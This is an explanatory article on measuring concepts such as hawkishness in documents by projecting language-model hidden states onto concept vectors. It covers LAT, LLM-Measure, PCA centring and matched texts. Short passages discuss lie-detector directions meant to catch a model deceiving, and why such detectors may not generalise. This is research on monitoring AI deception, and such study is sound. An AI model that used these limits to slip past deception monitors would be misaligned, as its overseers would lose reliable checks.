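# Scoring text with concept vectors read from a language model's internal activations

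## What a concept vector is and how it gives a text a score

A concept vector is a direction in a language model's activations, the numbers it computes while processing text, that runs from one idea to its opposite. One example runs from "dovish" to "hawkish", the words economists use for central bankers who lean towards lower or higher interest rates. To score a document such as a speech or a review, researchers pass it through the model, record the activations, and calculate how far they lie towards one end of the direction. This gives a single score for each document, which can be used in a chart or a regression. The method needs a model whose activations the researcher can record, which for most people means one with downloadable weights.

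### From a text to a hidden state

A language model first splits a text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and converts each token into a list of numbers. *Computational Basis of Large Language Models' Decision Making in Social Simulation* (Ma, 2026) describes this process for Llama 3.1-8B, a mid-sized model with public weights. The model's vocabulary has 128,256 tokens, and each token in a text starts as a list of 4,096 numbers. The list then passes through 32 layers. Each layer draws in information from other tokens (attention), transforms the result, and adds it to the list. The list after a given layer is the token's hidden state, or activation, at that layer. A 500-token speech produces 16,000 hidden states, or over 65 million numbers, so anyone who wants one score per speech has to decide which hidden states to use.

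Most of those states reflect only part of the text, because models of this kind read from left to right and attention lets a token draw only on itself and the tokens before it. In "The bank will not raise rates", the hidden state at "bank" cannot reflect the "not". Only the last token's state can draw on the whole text, so many methods use it as a summary of the document. But Lin, Li and colleagues (2025) warn in *Causal2Vec* that this state depends heavily on the tokens near the end of the input, which can skew the summary of a long text.

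There is also some reason to expect a judgement at that position if the wording around the document invites one, because the model predicts the next token from the last hidden state. *Representation Engineering for Large-Language Models* (Bartoszcze, Munshi and colleagues, 2025) describes a template that asks the model to consider the amount of some concept in a passage and ends just before the amount would be given. The next token would have to give that amount, so the state before it is a natural place to look for the model's judgement.

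Pooling reduces a text's many tokens to one result. Last-token pooling keeps only the final token's state. Mean pooling averages the states of all the tokens, which may suit a quality like sentiment that is spread over a whole review, although the states of early tokens contain no information about later ones. Max pooling scores each token separately and keeps the highest score, because a single phrase can be enough to show that a concept is present.

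### From a hidden state to a score

Suppose each hidden state has only three numbers, and the hidden states of a batch of hawkish statements average (3, 2, 2) while those of a dovish batch average (1, 1, 0). Subtracting the dovish average from the hawkish one gives w = (2, 1, 2). This is a mean difference, the simplest kind of concept vector, and it points from the dovish pole to the hawkish one.

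The dot product w · h gives a score to a new text with hidden state h. It is the sum of the products from multiplying the two lists number by number. Dividing it by the length of w, here √(4 + 1 + 4) = 3, gives the projection, which is how far h extends along the direction of w. Dividing the projection by the length of h gives the cosine of the angle between w and h, which is always between −1 and 1.

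| Text | Hidden state h | Dot product | Projection | Cosine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Rates must rise until inflation falls." | (4, 1, 3) | 15 | 5 | 0.98 |
| "We can afford to cut rates now." | (1, 3, −1) | 3 | 1 | 0.30 |

The hawkish sentence scores higher, as it should. The dovish sentence also has a positive score, which is not a mistake, because zero has no special meaning on a raw projection. On this scale the average dovish statement scores 1 and the average hawkish statement scores 4, so the midpoint is 2.5. A score is meaningful when compared with other scores or with the averages of the two poles, but its sign alone means little unless someone has first recentered the scale.

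Projection and cosine can also rank texts differently. If the second text's three numbers are multiplied by five, its projection rises to 5, matching the first text's, while its cosine stays at 0.30. Cosine ignores the length of the hidden state, which helps if the length is noise but hurts if it carries information. Ma also warns, based on earlier work on embeddings, that training can stretch or shrink the axes of such a space, which changes the cosines but not the model's predictions. Ma therefore uses cosine only to judge whether two directions agree, and uses the dot product to measure strength.

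AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) is the usual measure of how good a set of scores is. It is the probability that a random text with the concept scores higher than a random text without it. Suppose two hawkish texts score 5 and 2, and two dovish texts score 3 and 1. The hawkish text scores higher in three of the four possible hawkish–dovish pairs, so the AUROC is 0.75. Guessing gives an AUROC of 0.5, and perfect sorting gives 1.

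In *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, Sadeghi and Becker (2026) used three models of 8 to 12 billion parameters to score true and false answers to quiz questions, and positive and negative Yelp reviews. Their best directions reached 0.96 to 0.98 on texts not used to build them. The plain mean difference reached only 0.60 to 0.89 on the same texts, because it doesn't account for how widely the texts at each pole scatter.

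AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, so stretching the scale at any point doesn't change it. A value of 0.97 shows that the scores separate the two poles well. It doesn't show whether a text at 4 is twice as hawkish as a text at 2, or whether the mild and mixed documents in between are in the right order. Those are harder tests, and they matter to a researcher who wants to measure degrees of hawkishness.

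### The assumption that a concept has a direction

All of this assumes that the model represents the concept as a direction in its activations, an idea called the linear representation hypothesis. The strong form of the hypothesis holds that every feature a network uses corresponds to a direction, and the weak form holds that some do. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) judges the strong form "almost certainly false" for today's language models but finds plenty of support for the weak form.

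Days of the week are the standard counterexample. A model can arrange them in a circle, with Sunday next to Monday, and *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (Yao, Li and Liu, 2026) notes that no single direction can represent such a two-dimensional structure. Other failures are harder to foresee. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) cites work in which researchers found a linear form for the relation between a country and its capital, which is very common in training text, but not for the relation between a company and its chief executive, which is less common.

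Whether a linear classifier can read a concept from a model's hidden states can depend on how the concept is defined. In a case from the same survey, researchers trained a small model on records of the board game Othello and tried to read the position of the pieces from its hidden states with a linear classifier. The classifier was only 62 to 75 per cent accurate at telling which squares were black and which white, but 99 per cent accurate at telling which pieces belonged to the player about to move and which to the opponent. The hidden states did contain the positions, but described by whose turn it was rather than by colour. Lee and colleagues conclude that asking whether the hypothesis is true makes sense only for a specified model, layer, feature and set of texts.

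So the hypothesis needs to be checked for "hawkish" or "populist". The calculation gives a score whether or not the hypothesis holds, because we can take the difference between the mean activations of any two batches of text and project any document's activations onto it.

A higher score may not always mean the same thing. For properties that come in degrees, it may well mean more of the property. For properties that a thing either has or lacks, *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) suggests reading the size of an activation as the strength of the evidence in the input. On that reading, a high score for "this text is about a court case" would mean that the text is plainly about one. Many concepts in social science don't fit neatly into either group, and a score for hawkishness could mix how hawkish a speaker is with how openly the speaker shows it.

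### Scoring a text, reading the model, steering the model

Researchers put the same kind of vector to three uses, and evidence for one does not automatically carry over to the others.

Scoring concerns the document. The question is whether this speech is hawkish, and a human reader could in principle check the answer.

Other researchers use text to learn about the model itself, such as whether it treats a claim as true or is about to deceive. The right answer is then much harder to establish. Sadeghi and Becker built a direction for "unknown" from 4,000 trivia questions. They let each model answer every question six times and compared the questions that drew at least one correct answer with those that drew none. The best version of the direction separated the two groups with an AUROC of 0.915 to 0.945, depending on the model. They caution that their labels record whether a correct answer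 turned up in six tries, not whether the model knows the fact. In most of the cases without a correct answer, the model had declined to answer, so the mean difference largely separates declining from answering correctly.

Steering means adding the vector to the hidden states while the model runs, to change what it writes. In the models that Sadeghi and Becker tried, the direction that detected a concept best was not the best one for steering. For truthfulness, the best direction for scoring moved the models' preference for true answers only 21 to 64 per cent as far as the mean difference did, when both disturbed unrelated text equally.

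Yao and colleagues give a mathematical reason to distinguish steering vectors, which are displacements of the hidden state, from scoring vectors, which are sets of weights on its coordinates. If someone doubles every value of the hidden state's first coordinate, the steering vector's first entry must double too, but the scoring vector's first entry must halve to keep the scores the same. The two are easy to confuse because a computer stores both as lists of 4,096 numbers. Lee and colleagues also stress that a concept can be readable from a hidden state without the model using it to produce its output. A vector's success at steering is therefore only weak evidence that it will score well, and good scores reveal little about what drives the model's behaviour.

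### What came before

People measured ideas in text long before language models existed. The simplest method is to count words from lists, such as hawkish and dovish words, and compare the totals. Topic models, which came later, find groups of words that tend to occur together and describe each document as a mixture of those groups. Kozlowski, Taddy and Evans (2018) objected in *The Geometry of Culture* that tools like topic models are badly suited to questions of degree, such as how masculine or high in status something is in a culture.

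Their alternative used word embeddings, which give each word a vector based on the words that appear near it in a large body of text. They subtracted the vector for "woman" from the vector for "man", did the same with "she" and "he" and other pairs, and averaged the differences to get a gender axis onto which they could project any other word. (They first scaled every vector to the same length, so projection and cosine rank words in the same order.) To test the axes, they asked 398 Americans to rate 59 items, including foods, sports and occupations, for gender, class and race. With vectors trained on Google News, the gender projections correlated with the ratings at 0.88. Across four sets of vectors, the correlations ranged from 0.40 to 0.60 for class and from 0.17 to 0.70 for race. Even in this early form, the quality of the scale depended on the concept and on the text used to train the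 vectors.

An embedding of this type gives a word the same vector in every sentence, whereas hidden states vary with context. Kozlowski and Boutyline (2026), in *Semantic Structure of Feature Space in Large Language Models*, applied the method to hidden states. They built 32 axes, each from ten pairs of opposites, and projected 360 words onto them. The correlations with human ratings ranged from just above 0.3 to above 0.8. The axes also overlapped. If all 32 were independent, any three would account for about 9 per cent of the variation among them, but the first three components accounted for more than 45 per cent in a small Llama model and more than 33 per cent in a large one. Human ratings show a similar overlap, so it may accurately reflect how people associate ideas, but it complicates measurement because a score on one axis is partly a score on the axes it overlaps with.

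The other source of the method is research on image models. In *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*, Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2017) collected pictures that showed a concept, such as stripes, along with random pictures. They trained a linear classifier to tell the two sets apart by their activations and called the direction perpendicular to its boundary a concept activation vector. They could also train on two contrasting concepts and place a picture on a scale between them, much as a text scale does. When they sorted pictures of stripes by closeness to a "CEO" vector, the top three were pinstripes. Even a random set of pictures yields a vector, so they retrained the classifier, typically 500 times with new random pictures, and trusted only concepts whose results stayed consistent.

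### Where the scale should come from

Researchers differ most in how they tell the model which concept they mean. Some write two prompts that are identical except that each names a different pole of the concept, as in the method LLM-Measure. This needs no labelled data, but the result then depends on a few words. Nguyen and Leng (2025), in *Toward a Flexible Framework for Linear Representation Hypothesis*, show that a pair of words may not isolate a single concept, since "king" and "queen" differ in gender but also in their first letter and in their rank in a pack of cards. Truthfulness has no such pair, because no single word makes "The earth is flat" untrue.

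One way to address that is to use longer examples. Some researchers build the vector from matched texts, such as stories that express opposite poles of the concept, and hope that everything else cancels out. Others fit a linear probe, a simple classifier or regression on the hidden states, to documents that people have labelled. This ties the scale to human judgement, but also to any other difference between the labelled groups.

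One can also ask the model directly instead of reading its hidden states. In their steering tests, Kozlowski and Boutyline asked the models which of two opposite words they associated more with a given word and recorded the probability of each reply. Asking takes little effort and works with models whose internals only the developer can record, so anyone who prefers a concept vector has to show that it captures something the model's answer misses. Researchers also disagree about how much a score changes when someone rewords the prompt or picks another layer, and about whether a "hawkish" direction tracks hawkishness or merely talk of inflation. A direction built from central-bank speeches also may not work on newspaper columns.

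## Defining the scale with two opposed prompts

A researcher who wants to score ten thousand central-bank speeches for hawkishness could pay people to label a few hundred of them. This takes money and time, the labellers will disagree about some speeches, and the resulting scale may measure some other difference between the labelled groups. The researcher could instead describe the two poles in words and rely on what the model has already learned. A model trained on a large amount of economic writing has probably learned what people mean by "hawkish", so the researcher only has to find the corresponding direction in its hidden states.

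Opposed prompts also make each text its own control. For example, the model might read a speech once with a question about its hawkish traits and once with a question about its dovish ones. The topic, length, date and speaker are the same both times, so their effects should largely cancel when the researcher subtracts one hidden state from the other. Because the definition of the concept is a few sentences of English, other researchers can read it, dispute it, and rerun the scoring with a different definition.

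### Linear artificial tomography

This work starts from linear artificial tomography (LAT), which Zou, Phan and colleagues introduced in *Representation Engineering* (2023) and modelled on brain scans. It has three steps.

The first step is to choose some texts and a prompt template. As described earlier, the template stops just before stating the amount of the concept, so for risk it ends with "The amount of risk in the scenario is". The texts need no labels, and the model can write them itself. The template matters more than the texts. Zou and colleagues found that striking examples of a concept did not reliably produce a clear signal without it.

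In the second step, the researcher runs the texts through the model and records a hidden state for each, by default that of the last token. In the third step, the researcher pairs the texts at random, subtracts one hidden state from the other in each pair, scales the differences to the same length and applies principal component analysis (PCA). PCA finds the direction in which the scaled differences spread out most, called the first principal component, and this PCA direction becomes the concept vector. Between 5 and 128 pairs are usually enough.

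Randomly pairing unlabelled texts adds no information about the concept. Leaving the scaling aside, the differences between paired hidden states vary in the same directions as the hidden states themselves, with twice the variance. In effect, LAT finds the main way in which the texts differ when the model reads them inside the template. The vector will track risk if the template makes risk the biggest difference between the hidden states, and something else if it doesn't.

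In *AXBENCH*, Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025) ran the same calculation without a template of this kind. They scored texts for 500 concepts with two Gemma 2 models, using the hidden states of all the tokens. LAT on random pairs reached an average AUROC of 0.712, but in one of the four combinations of model and layer it reached only 0.572, little better than guessing. The mean difference, which requires labels showing which texts contain the concept, reached 0.942 with the same training texts. These results show that PCA alone doesn't reliably find the intended concept, though they aren't a fair test of the full method.

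The results are much better with the template. Zou and colleagues tested a truthfulness direction on TruthfulQA, a set of multiple-choice questions that invite popular misconceptions and have one true answer each. They compared it with the usual evaluation, which takes the answer to which the model assigns the highest probability. For a second comparison, they prompted the model to rate the truthfulness of each answer on a seven-step scale from "very low" to "very high", and weighted the steps by their probabilities. The figures below are the percentages of questions that the chat versions of Llama 2 answered correctly.

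| Model size | Most probable answer | Asking for a rating | LAT, with three different sets of texts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 billion | 31.0 | 32.2 | 55.0 to 58.9 |
| 13 billion | 35.9 | 50.3 | 49.6 to 54.2 |
| 70 billion | 29.9 | 59.2 | 65.9 to 69.8 |

One of the three sets was just five examples that the model had generated, and it did about as well as the best of the others. The procedure still needed some labels, because PCA doesn't show which end of the direction is truthful and someone has to choose a layer. To make these two decisions, the researchers used 25 labelled questions with one set of texts and five more generated examples with another. The advantage over asking the model was also small for the 13-billion-parameter model, which the best-known social-science version of the method uses.

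A further experiment tested whether a misleading hint changes the scores. The researchers added a remark to the prompt in which the user guesses a randomly chosen answer and is curious what the model thinks. When the 13-billion-parameter model judged the happiness of everyday scenarios, the hint cut accuracy from 78.7 to 66.6 per cent when the model was asked for its answer. LAT fell from 80.4 to 71.7 per cent with the last token's hidden state, but only from 78.6 to 76.9 per cent with the hidden state at the word "happiness" in the template. On TruthfulQA, LAT lost 24 per cent of its accuracy with the last token's state, slightly more than asking did, but only about 1 per cent with the state at the token "truth". Since the model produces its answer from the last token's state, it makes sense that a hint that changes the answer also changes this state.

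LAT has a second form for what Zou and colleagues call functions, which are things a model does, such as lying, rather than properties of a text. The researchers run the same text through the model under two opposed prompts, one telling it to pretend to be an honest person making statements about the world and the other telling it to pretend to be a dishonest one. They subtract one hidden state from the other and, in a step that turns out to be important, reverse the sign of every second difference before applying PCA.

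### LLM-Measure, step by step

Yang, Duan and colleagues (2024), in *LLM-Measure*, adapted opposed prompts to measure concepts in documents. They used the 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 chat model, whose hidden states each contain 5,120 numbers. They measured the stance of the Federal Reserve, the US central bank, as follows.

1. Draw 64 texts at random from the collection.
2. Insert each text into a hawkish prompt. The prompt tells the model to act as a financial analyst, defines "hawkish" (restraint in growing the money supply, concern about inflation, higher short-term borrowing costs) and asks which traits suggest that the text is hawkish. It then begins the model's reply with "The traits making it sound like hawkish include". Record the hidden state of the last token at the last layer.
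3. Do the same with a dovish prompt, and subtract the dovish hidden state from the hawkish one. This gives 64 difference vectors.
4. Standardise the differences: for each of the 5,120 coordinates, subtract its mean over the 64 vectors and divide by its standard deviation.
5. Apply PCA and take the first component as the concept vector.
6. Look at the texts with the highest and lowest scores. If the hawkish ones are at the bottom, reverse the vector.
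7. Score every text in the collection under a merged prompt, which gives both definitions and begins the reply with "The traits contribute to the monetary policy stance include". Standardise its hidden state with the means and standard deviations from step 4, then project it onto the vector.

If a text is longer than 1,000 tokens, the method cuts it into chunks and averages their hidden states.

The two opposed prompts are deliberately leading, to push the same text towards each pole in turn. One is a request for the speech's hawkish traits and the other for its dovish traits, whether or not the speech has any.

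Step 6 reintroduces human judgement, but only a little, because the researcher has just two possibilities to choose between. If the researcher can't tell the top texts from the bottom ones, the vector is no good. The check is loose, though, because the texts at the two ends may still look right when the scale mostly measures something that correlates with hawkishness.

Step 7 takes means and standard deviations computed from differences between hidden states and applies them to the hidden states themselves, which lie in a different region of the space. The raw scores can therefore be far from zero. In Yang and colleagues' study of hotel reviews, they ran from 94.40 to 110.28, with a mean of 107.18 and a standard deviation of 1.33. Yet the study lists the lowest-scoring review at −9.6 and the highest at 2.3, and treats a negative sign as indicating the negative pole. Subtracting the mean score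 of all the reviews and dividing by the standard deviation gives these figures, up to rounding: (94.40 − 107.18) / 1.33 = −9.6. A positive score therefore means only that a review scored above the average for this collection, and the same review could have a negative score in another.

The division also changes the direction of the scale. Suppose the gap between the two prompts has a standard deviation of 0.1 in one coordinate and 1 in another, and the concept vector gives both the same weight. A one-unit increase in the first coordinate then raises a text's score ten times as much as a one-unit increase in the second. Coordinates where the gap varies little therefore have a large influence on the scores, whether or not they have much to do with the concept.

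### Three replications

Yang and colleagues tested the method on three concepts that other researchers had already measured. For each concept, they ran separate regressions of a real-world outcome on scores from their method, from an established method, and from prompting, where they asked the same Llama model for a number between 0 and 100. The coefficients below show how much the outcome changes when the score rises by one standard deviation. The t-values, in brackets, are the coefficients divided by their standard errors. By convention, a t-value above about 2 or below about -2 is statistically significant.

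| Concept and outcome | Number of observations | Established method | Prompting | LLM-Measure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hawkishness and ten-year Treasury yield | 62 | 0.252 (2.95) | 0.159 (1.78) | 0.382 (4.96) |
| Corporate innovation and R&D spending | 5,237 | 0.010 (3.19) | 0.035 (11.41) | 0.031 (10.15) |
| Information overload and review helpfulness | 10,000 | −0.018 (−2.55) | 0.024 (3.10) | −0.044 (−5.70) |

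The Federal Reserve study is the most impressive because LLM-Measure, which used no labels, outperformed an established method that did. That method used RoBERTa, a smaller language model that other researchers had trained on sentences labelled by hand as hawkish or dovish. The texts were transcripts of 62 press conferences between 2011 and 2022, and each conference's score was the average over its roughly 81 sentences. LLM-Measure accounted for 29 per cent of the variation in ten-year yields, against 13 per cent for RoBERTa and 5 per cent for prompting. It also performed best for three-month and one-year yields, where prompting showed no significant relationship.

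But the sample has only 62 conferences, and they are not independent. Yields move slowly, so they are usually similar at consecutive conferences, and the stance score is the only explanatory variable in the regression. The t-values of all three methods are therefore probably too high. A better analysis may well give the same ranking, but the evidence for it is weaker than it appears.

Prompting, the simpler method, did slightly better than the concept vector in the study of innovation. The study used the question-and-answer parts of earnings calls by 2,101 companies from 2016 to 2020, and the regression controlled for company size. Both methods had coefficients at least three times that of the established method, which counts words from a list. Yang and colleagues respond that prompting is too sensitive to wording to be reliable, but that is a separate question from how well it did on this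 test.

Earlier research had found that people rate overloaded reviews as less helpful. In the third study, LLM-Measure gave the same result and prompting gave the opposite one, which Yang and colleagues attribute to errors in the scores from prompting. Their definitions suggest another explanation. The prompts never mention overload. They describe a complex review as comprehensive and detailed, with "nuanced insights into the hotel experience", and a concise one as superficial and lacking depth. Most travellers would find the first kind more helpful. If so, prompting may have measured the concept in the prompt correctly, and the negative coefficient from LLM-Measure needs explaining instead.

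The scale may partly measure complaint, though the evidence is only three reviews at each end. The three with the lowest scores are one or two lines long and full of praise. Of the three with the highest, one is a long, favourable review with restaurant tips, but the other two are angry complaints. The review with the second-highest score of the 10,000 has only about 100 words, fewer than the median of 120. The regression controls for the number of words and for whether the star rating was high or low, but reviews within the same rating group can still differ widely in tone. The practical effect was small, as the full regression explained 6.5 per cent of the variation in helpfulness with LLM-Measure and 6.3 per cent with either rival.

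A correlation with an outcome is indirect evidence that a score measures the right thing. Bond yields depend on inflation as well as on the central bank's stance, so a score that merely counted mentions of inflation could also correlate with yields, perhaps more strongly than a perfect measure of hawkishness would. The researchers relied on regressions, but for the Federal Reserve they could have checked the score more directly by testing whether it was higher for the sentences that people had already labelled hawkish to train RoBERTa.

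The comparison with prompting is also narrow, since it tested only one model, from 2023 with 13 billion parameters, and one way of asking. It shows that the model's hidden states held information about monetary policy that its answers did not convey well. Current models answer such questions far better, and there are better ways to get a score from them. Hazenoot (2026) still found that the model's own response was weaker than a method based on hidden states for financial texts about environmental, social and governance issues, but that method was a linear probe and needed labels.

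### Rewording the prompts

Yang and colleagues see stability as one of the main advantages of their method. To test it, they reworded the definitions, scored the texts again, and correlated the new scores with the old ones. On information overload, the correlation was 0.958 for LLM-Measure and 0.539 for prompting. They ran a similar test with reworded instructions, and also found that doubling the sample in step 1 from 64 texts to 128 made little difference.

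The correlation of 0.539 reflects disagreement from both the prompt's wording and random sampling. Yang and colleagues ran the model at a temperature of 1, so it picked each answer at random according to the probabilities it assigned. Two runs with the same prompt would also have produced different scores for many reviews. The researchers don't report how well two such runs agree, so we can't tell how much of the disagreement comes from the wording, or how serious a problem it is for prompting. LLM-Measure has no such randomness, because the hidden state for a given prompt and text is always the same. A fairer test would have used the prompted model's most probable answer, or an average over the possible answers.

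The rewording was also mild because it kept the prompts' final words, such as "The characteristics making the review complex include". LLM-Measure reads the hidden state at the end of that phrase, and Lin and colleagues warn that the last token's state depends heavily on the tokens just before it. The test therefore shows only that the scores hold up when synonyms replace words in the definition. A different ending could have a bigger effect, and later studies of prompt dependence vary more of the prompt.

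### Changing the prompt is not the same as changing the text

LLM-Measure builds its vector by changing the prompt while the text stays the same. It then uses the vector to compare different texts while the prompt stays the same. To see what this assumes, we can split the hidden state for a text x under a prompt p into three parts:

h(x, p) = T(x) + P(p) + I(x, p)

T depends only on the text and P only on the prompt. I is whatever remains, the part that depends on the combination of the two. Subtracting the dovish reading of a text from the hawkish one gives

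h(x, hawkish) − h(x, dovish) = [P(hawkish) − P(dovish)] + [I(x, hawkish) − I(x, dovish)].

The method is attractive because the subtraction removes T(x), which includes the speech's topic and length and the speaker's style. But if the model represents a speech as hawkish in the same way under both prompts, that representation is also part of T(x), and the subtraction removes what the researcher wants to measure.

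When the method scores two texts x and y under the merged prompt, P is the same for both, so the difference between them is

h(x, merged) − h(y, merged) = [T(x) − T(y)] + [I(x, merged) − I(y, merged)].

None of these terms appears in the previous equation. The scores can be right only if the model happens to use the same direction for a question about hawkishness and a hawkish text. If changing the prompt moves the hidden state along (1, 0), but hawkish and dovish speeches differ along (0, 1), every speech gets the same score.

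A shared direction is plausible because a hawkish speech and a question about hawkish traits both make words about inflation and restraint more likely in the reply, which the model predicts from the last hidden state. But "hawkish" or "dovish" comes right before the last token in the opposed prompts, so much of the difference between their two hidden states could be a trace of that word. The merged prompt has neither word in that position, so a direction that tracks the trace would not measure anything about the speeches. The correlations with bond yields and R&D spending suggest that the direction does capture something useful about the texts, at least in those cases.

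LAT doesn't have this gap when it measures a concept, because it uses the same template to build the vector from different texts and to score texts. Zou and colleagues reserved opposed prompts for functions like lying, where the instruction is meant to change what the model does. LLM-Measure instead uses opposed prompts to measure a property of the text.

Even for lying, a direction built from prompts may not work on other material. *Representation Engineering* reports success with such directions as lie detectors, but *Is this lie detector really just a lie detector*, a post on the Alignment Forum, objects that good results on a new set of true and false answers don't show that the detector responds only to lies. The post describes a similar detector built from contrasting honest and dishonest prompts. Adding to its training data made it more specific, but the improvement did not carry over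 to other domains.

### What centring removes

PCA itself causes a second problem. Standard PCA first subtracts the mean from all the vectors, a step called centring, and then finds the direction of greatest variation. Centring removes whatever the vectors have in common. When the vectors are differences between a hawkish and a dovish reading, this is the typical effect of switching from one pole to the other.

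Suppose three texts have differences of (4, −2), (4, 0) and (4, 2). Every text moves four units along the first axis when the prompt changes from dovish to hawkish, so this shared movement looks like the concept. The mean difference is (4, 0). Subtracting it leaves (0, −2), (0, 0) and (0, 2), whose first principal component is (0, 1), perpendicular to the shared movement. PCA has discarded the effect of the prompts and kept the variation around it. Im and Li (2025) point out in *A Unified Understanding and Evaluation of Steering Methods* that in the extreme case, where all the differences are identical, centring leaves only zeros and there is no first component.

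PCA can also fail to separate the two groups in real data. Im and Li used questions with two possible answers, one of which showed a certain behaviour, such as corrigibility (accepting correction by humans). They recorded the hidden states of a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model for both answers and compared several directions. The mean difference separated the corrigible answers from the others. The PCA direction didn't, because the two groups differed along a direction nearly perpendicular to it. The PCA direction was also worse for steering. Adding it made the model choose the refusing answer in 64 per cent of test questions, compared with 90 per cent for the mean difference. Im and Li present this as a test of Zou and colleagues' method, but their formula applies PCA to the plain differences, without the alternating signs.

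If we reverse the signs of half of the differences, their mean is close to zero, so centring removes almost nothing and the shared difference is
preserved. The second row of this table shows the simplest example, which includes every difference with both signs.

| Differences | After centring | First component |
|---|---|---|
| (4, −2), (4, 0), (4, 2) | (0, −2), (0, 0), (0, 2) | (0, 1) |
| The same three, plus (−4, 2), (−4, 0), (−4, −2) | Unchanged, because the mean is zero | (1, 0) |
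| (2, 0), (4, 0), (6, 0) | (−2, 0), (0, 0), (2, 0) | (1, 0) |

In the second row, the variance is 16 along the first axis and about 2.7 along the second, so PCA picks the first. The steering framework described in *EasySteer* (2025) offers a version of PCA that does this automatically. It subtracts the midpoint of each pair from both hidden states, so one becomes half the difference between them and the other becomes the negative of that. The framework also offers PCA on the plain differences, which loses the shared part if the PCA routine centres its input.

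The third row shows that centring can be harmless even when the signs are not mixed. Here the prompts move all the texts in the same direction, but some much further than others. *PCA, SVD, and Centering of Data* (2023) proves more generally that if the first component after centring is parallel to the mean, PCA would have found the same direction without centring. Shifts of such different sizes could plausibly occur with press conferences, where some sentences are about interest rates and others just thank a journalist for the question. Switching the prompt may have a large effect on the sentences about interest rates and a small one on the thanks.

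PCA on plain differences also works when the concept changes sign from pair to pair. A blog post by the research group EleutherAI describes an earlier method of this type, which looks for truth in pairs of contrasting statements. Typically, both texts in a pair contain the same question, followed by "yes" in one and "no" in the other, and the correct answer varies from pair to pair. The differences then share only the contrast between the words "yes" and "no", which centring removes. The contrast between true and false remains because its sign varies. The method still needs labels to decide which end is true.

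Mixing the signs helps only if the shared difference is large compared with the variation around it. If the three differences were (4, −6), (4, 0) and (4, 6), the variance along the second axis would be 24, and PCA would choose that axis even with both signs included. Something similar may have happened in Im and Li's data. Their texts end in an answer letter, and if the corrigible answer is sometimes A and sometimes B, the letter could easily move the hidden state further than corrigibility does. The mean difference avoids this because the effects of the two letters largely cancel in the average.

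Whether a study mixes the signs can depend on how the data were arranged. Floyed (2024), in *Source code for panda_guard.role.defenses.repe_utils.rep_readers*, adapted the code of Zou and colleagues for another project. The program subtracts the mean before it applies PCA and does not reverse half of the vectors at that point. It accepts pairs in either order, because it later chooses the sign of the direction by looking up which member of each pair is positive. But if the positive text always comes first, subtracting the mean removes the shared difference, and the program gives no warning. Shuffling the order preserves that difference.

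LLM-Measure appears to have this problem. Yang and colleagues always subtract the negative reading from the positive one, standardise the differences to a mean of zero, and describe no mixing of signs. In the equations above, centring removes all of P(hawkish) − P(dovish) but only the average of the I terms. The concept vector then comes only from how the prompts' effect varies from text to text.

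This may be less damaging than it sounds, because the removed part includes the effect of the words "hawkish" and "dovish" themselves, which is useless for comparing speeches. The remaining variation could reflect the text's stance, if a question about hawkish traits affects the model differently when the speech has many of them. But it could equally reflect the text's length, topic or tone. The angry reviews near the top of the overload scale would fit this second explanation.

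In all three studies, the first component accounts for much more of the variation than any other, which Yang and colleagues take as a sign that their vector captures the concept. After centring, though, this shows only that the effect of the prompts varies mainly along one direction. That direction may have nothing to do with the concept, or with the effect that the prompts have on every text. They could have checked the second possibility by comparing the first component with the plain average of the same 64 differences, but they report no such comparison. If the two directions are close, centring did no harm, but if they are nearly perpendicular, the method works for a different reason from the one the paper gives.

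## Defining the scale with matched texts

LLM-Measure builds its vector by changing the prompt, but then uses the vector to compare texts. Researchers can avoid this mismatch by putting the contrast in the texts. Suppose a model reads two speeches under the same prompt, and the speeches are alike except that one is hawkish and the other dovish. The difference between their hidden states then comes from the text, as it does for any two documents being scored. The prompt's own effect cancels, and the prompt doesn't have to contain the word "hawkish" or "dovish". Researchers also don't have to assume that a question about hawkishness moves the hidden state in the same direction as a hawkish speech.

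Texts can also show a concept without naming it. For example, one story can describe a manager who admits a mistake, and the matching story a manager who hides it, without either using the word "honesty". But someone has to produce the texts, and any other consistent difference between the two sets ends up in the vector. If the hawkish speeches are also longer or angrier, the scale partly measures length or anger.

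### The mean difference

With n texts x₁ to xₙ at one pole and n texts y₁ to yₙ at the other, the mean difference is

w = (1/n) Σ h(xᵢ) − (1/n) Σ h(yᵢ).

Subtracting within each matched pair and then averaging gives the same vector, so matching doesn't change the calculation. It changes what cancels. Suppose hidden states have two numbers, and four short stories give these:

| Story | Hidden state |
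|---|---|
| Warm, set in an office | (3, 1) |
| Cold, set in an office | (1, 1) |
| Warm, set in a hospital | (4, 5) |
| Cold, set in a hospital | (2, 5) |

The warm stories average (3.5, 3) and the cold ones (1.5, 3), so w = (2, 0) and the effect of setting cancels. Using only the warm hospital story and the cold office story would give w = (3, 4), which reflects the hospital setting more than warmth. On that scale, the cold hospital story projects to 5.2 and the warm office story to 2.6, so the cold story wrongly scores as warmer. A large enough unmatched collection would balance the settings on average, but matching balances them from the start and needs fewer texts.

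The mean difference also avoids the centring problem because it keeps the shared difference between the poles. Some researchers still use PCA with paired texts. *On the Robustness of LLMs' Internal Representation of Code Correctness* (2026) describes both methods as prominent and centres the differences before applying PCA.

The simplest matched texts are sentences that differ in one word. *Cross-modal Steering Vectors Exist Across Both Image and Text Generation* (2026) uses a language model to list 100 subjects for each concept, then puts them into a template to make pairs such as "a chef is happy" and "a chef is sad". *Retrieval is Enough* (2026) similarly instructs an AI agent to write 25 pairs, varying the grammar and the professions so that the direction doesn't depend on one type of sentence.

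Pairs like these control almost everything, but they share a problem with opposed prompts. The chef sentences end in "happy" or "sad", so much of the difference between their activations may reflect those words rather than the concept, and a cheerful letter may contain neither word. For scoring real documents, it makes sense to build the vector from longer texts that express the concept the way documents do.

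### Emotion vectors

Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026) did this for 171 emotions in *Emotion Concepts and Their Function in a Large Language Model*. They studied Claude Sonnet 4.5, whose hidden states only its developer, Anthropic, can record, and they did not release their stories. Hollowell (2026) repeated the procedure with newly generated stories on Gemma 2 27B, which has public weights, in *Replicating the Geometry of Emotion Representations in a Base Open-Weights Model*. The procedure has four steps.

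1. Have Claude Sonnet 4.5 write 12 short stories for every combination of 171 emotions and 100 topics, which makes 205,200 stories. Each must convey its emotion without naming it.
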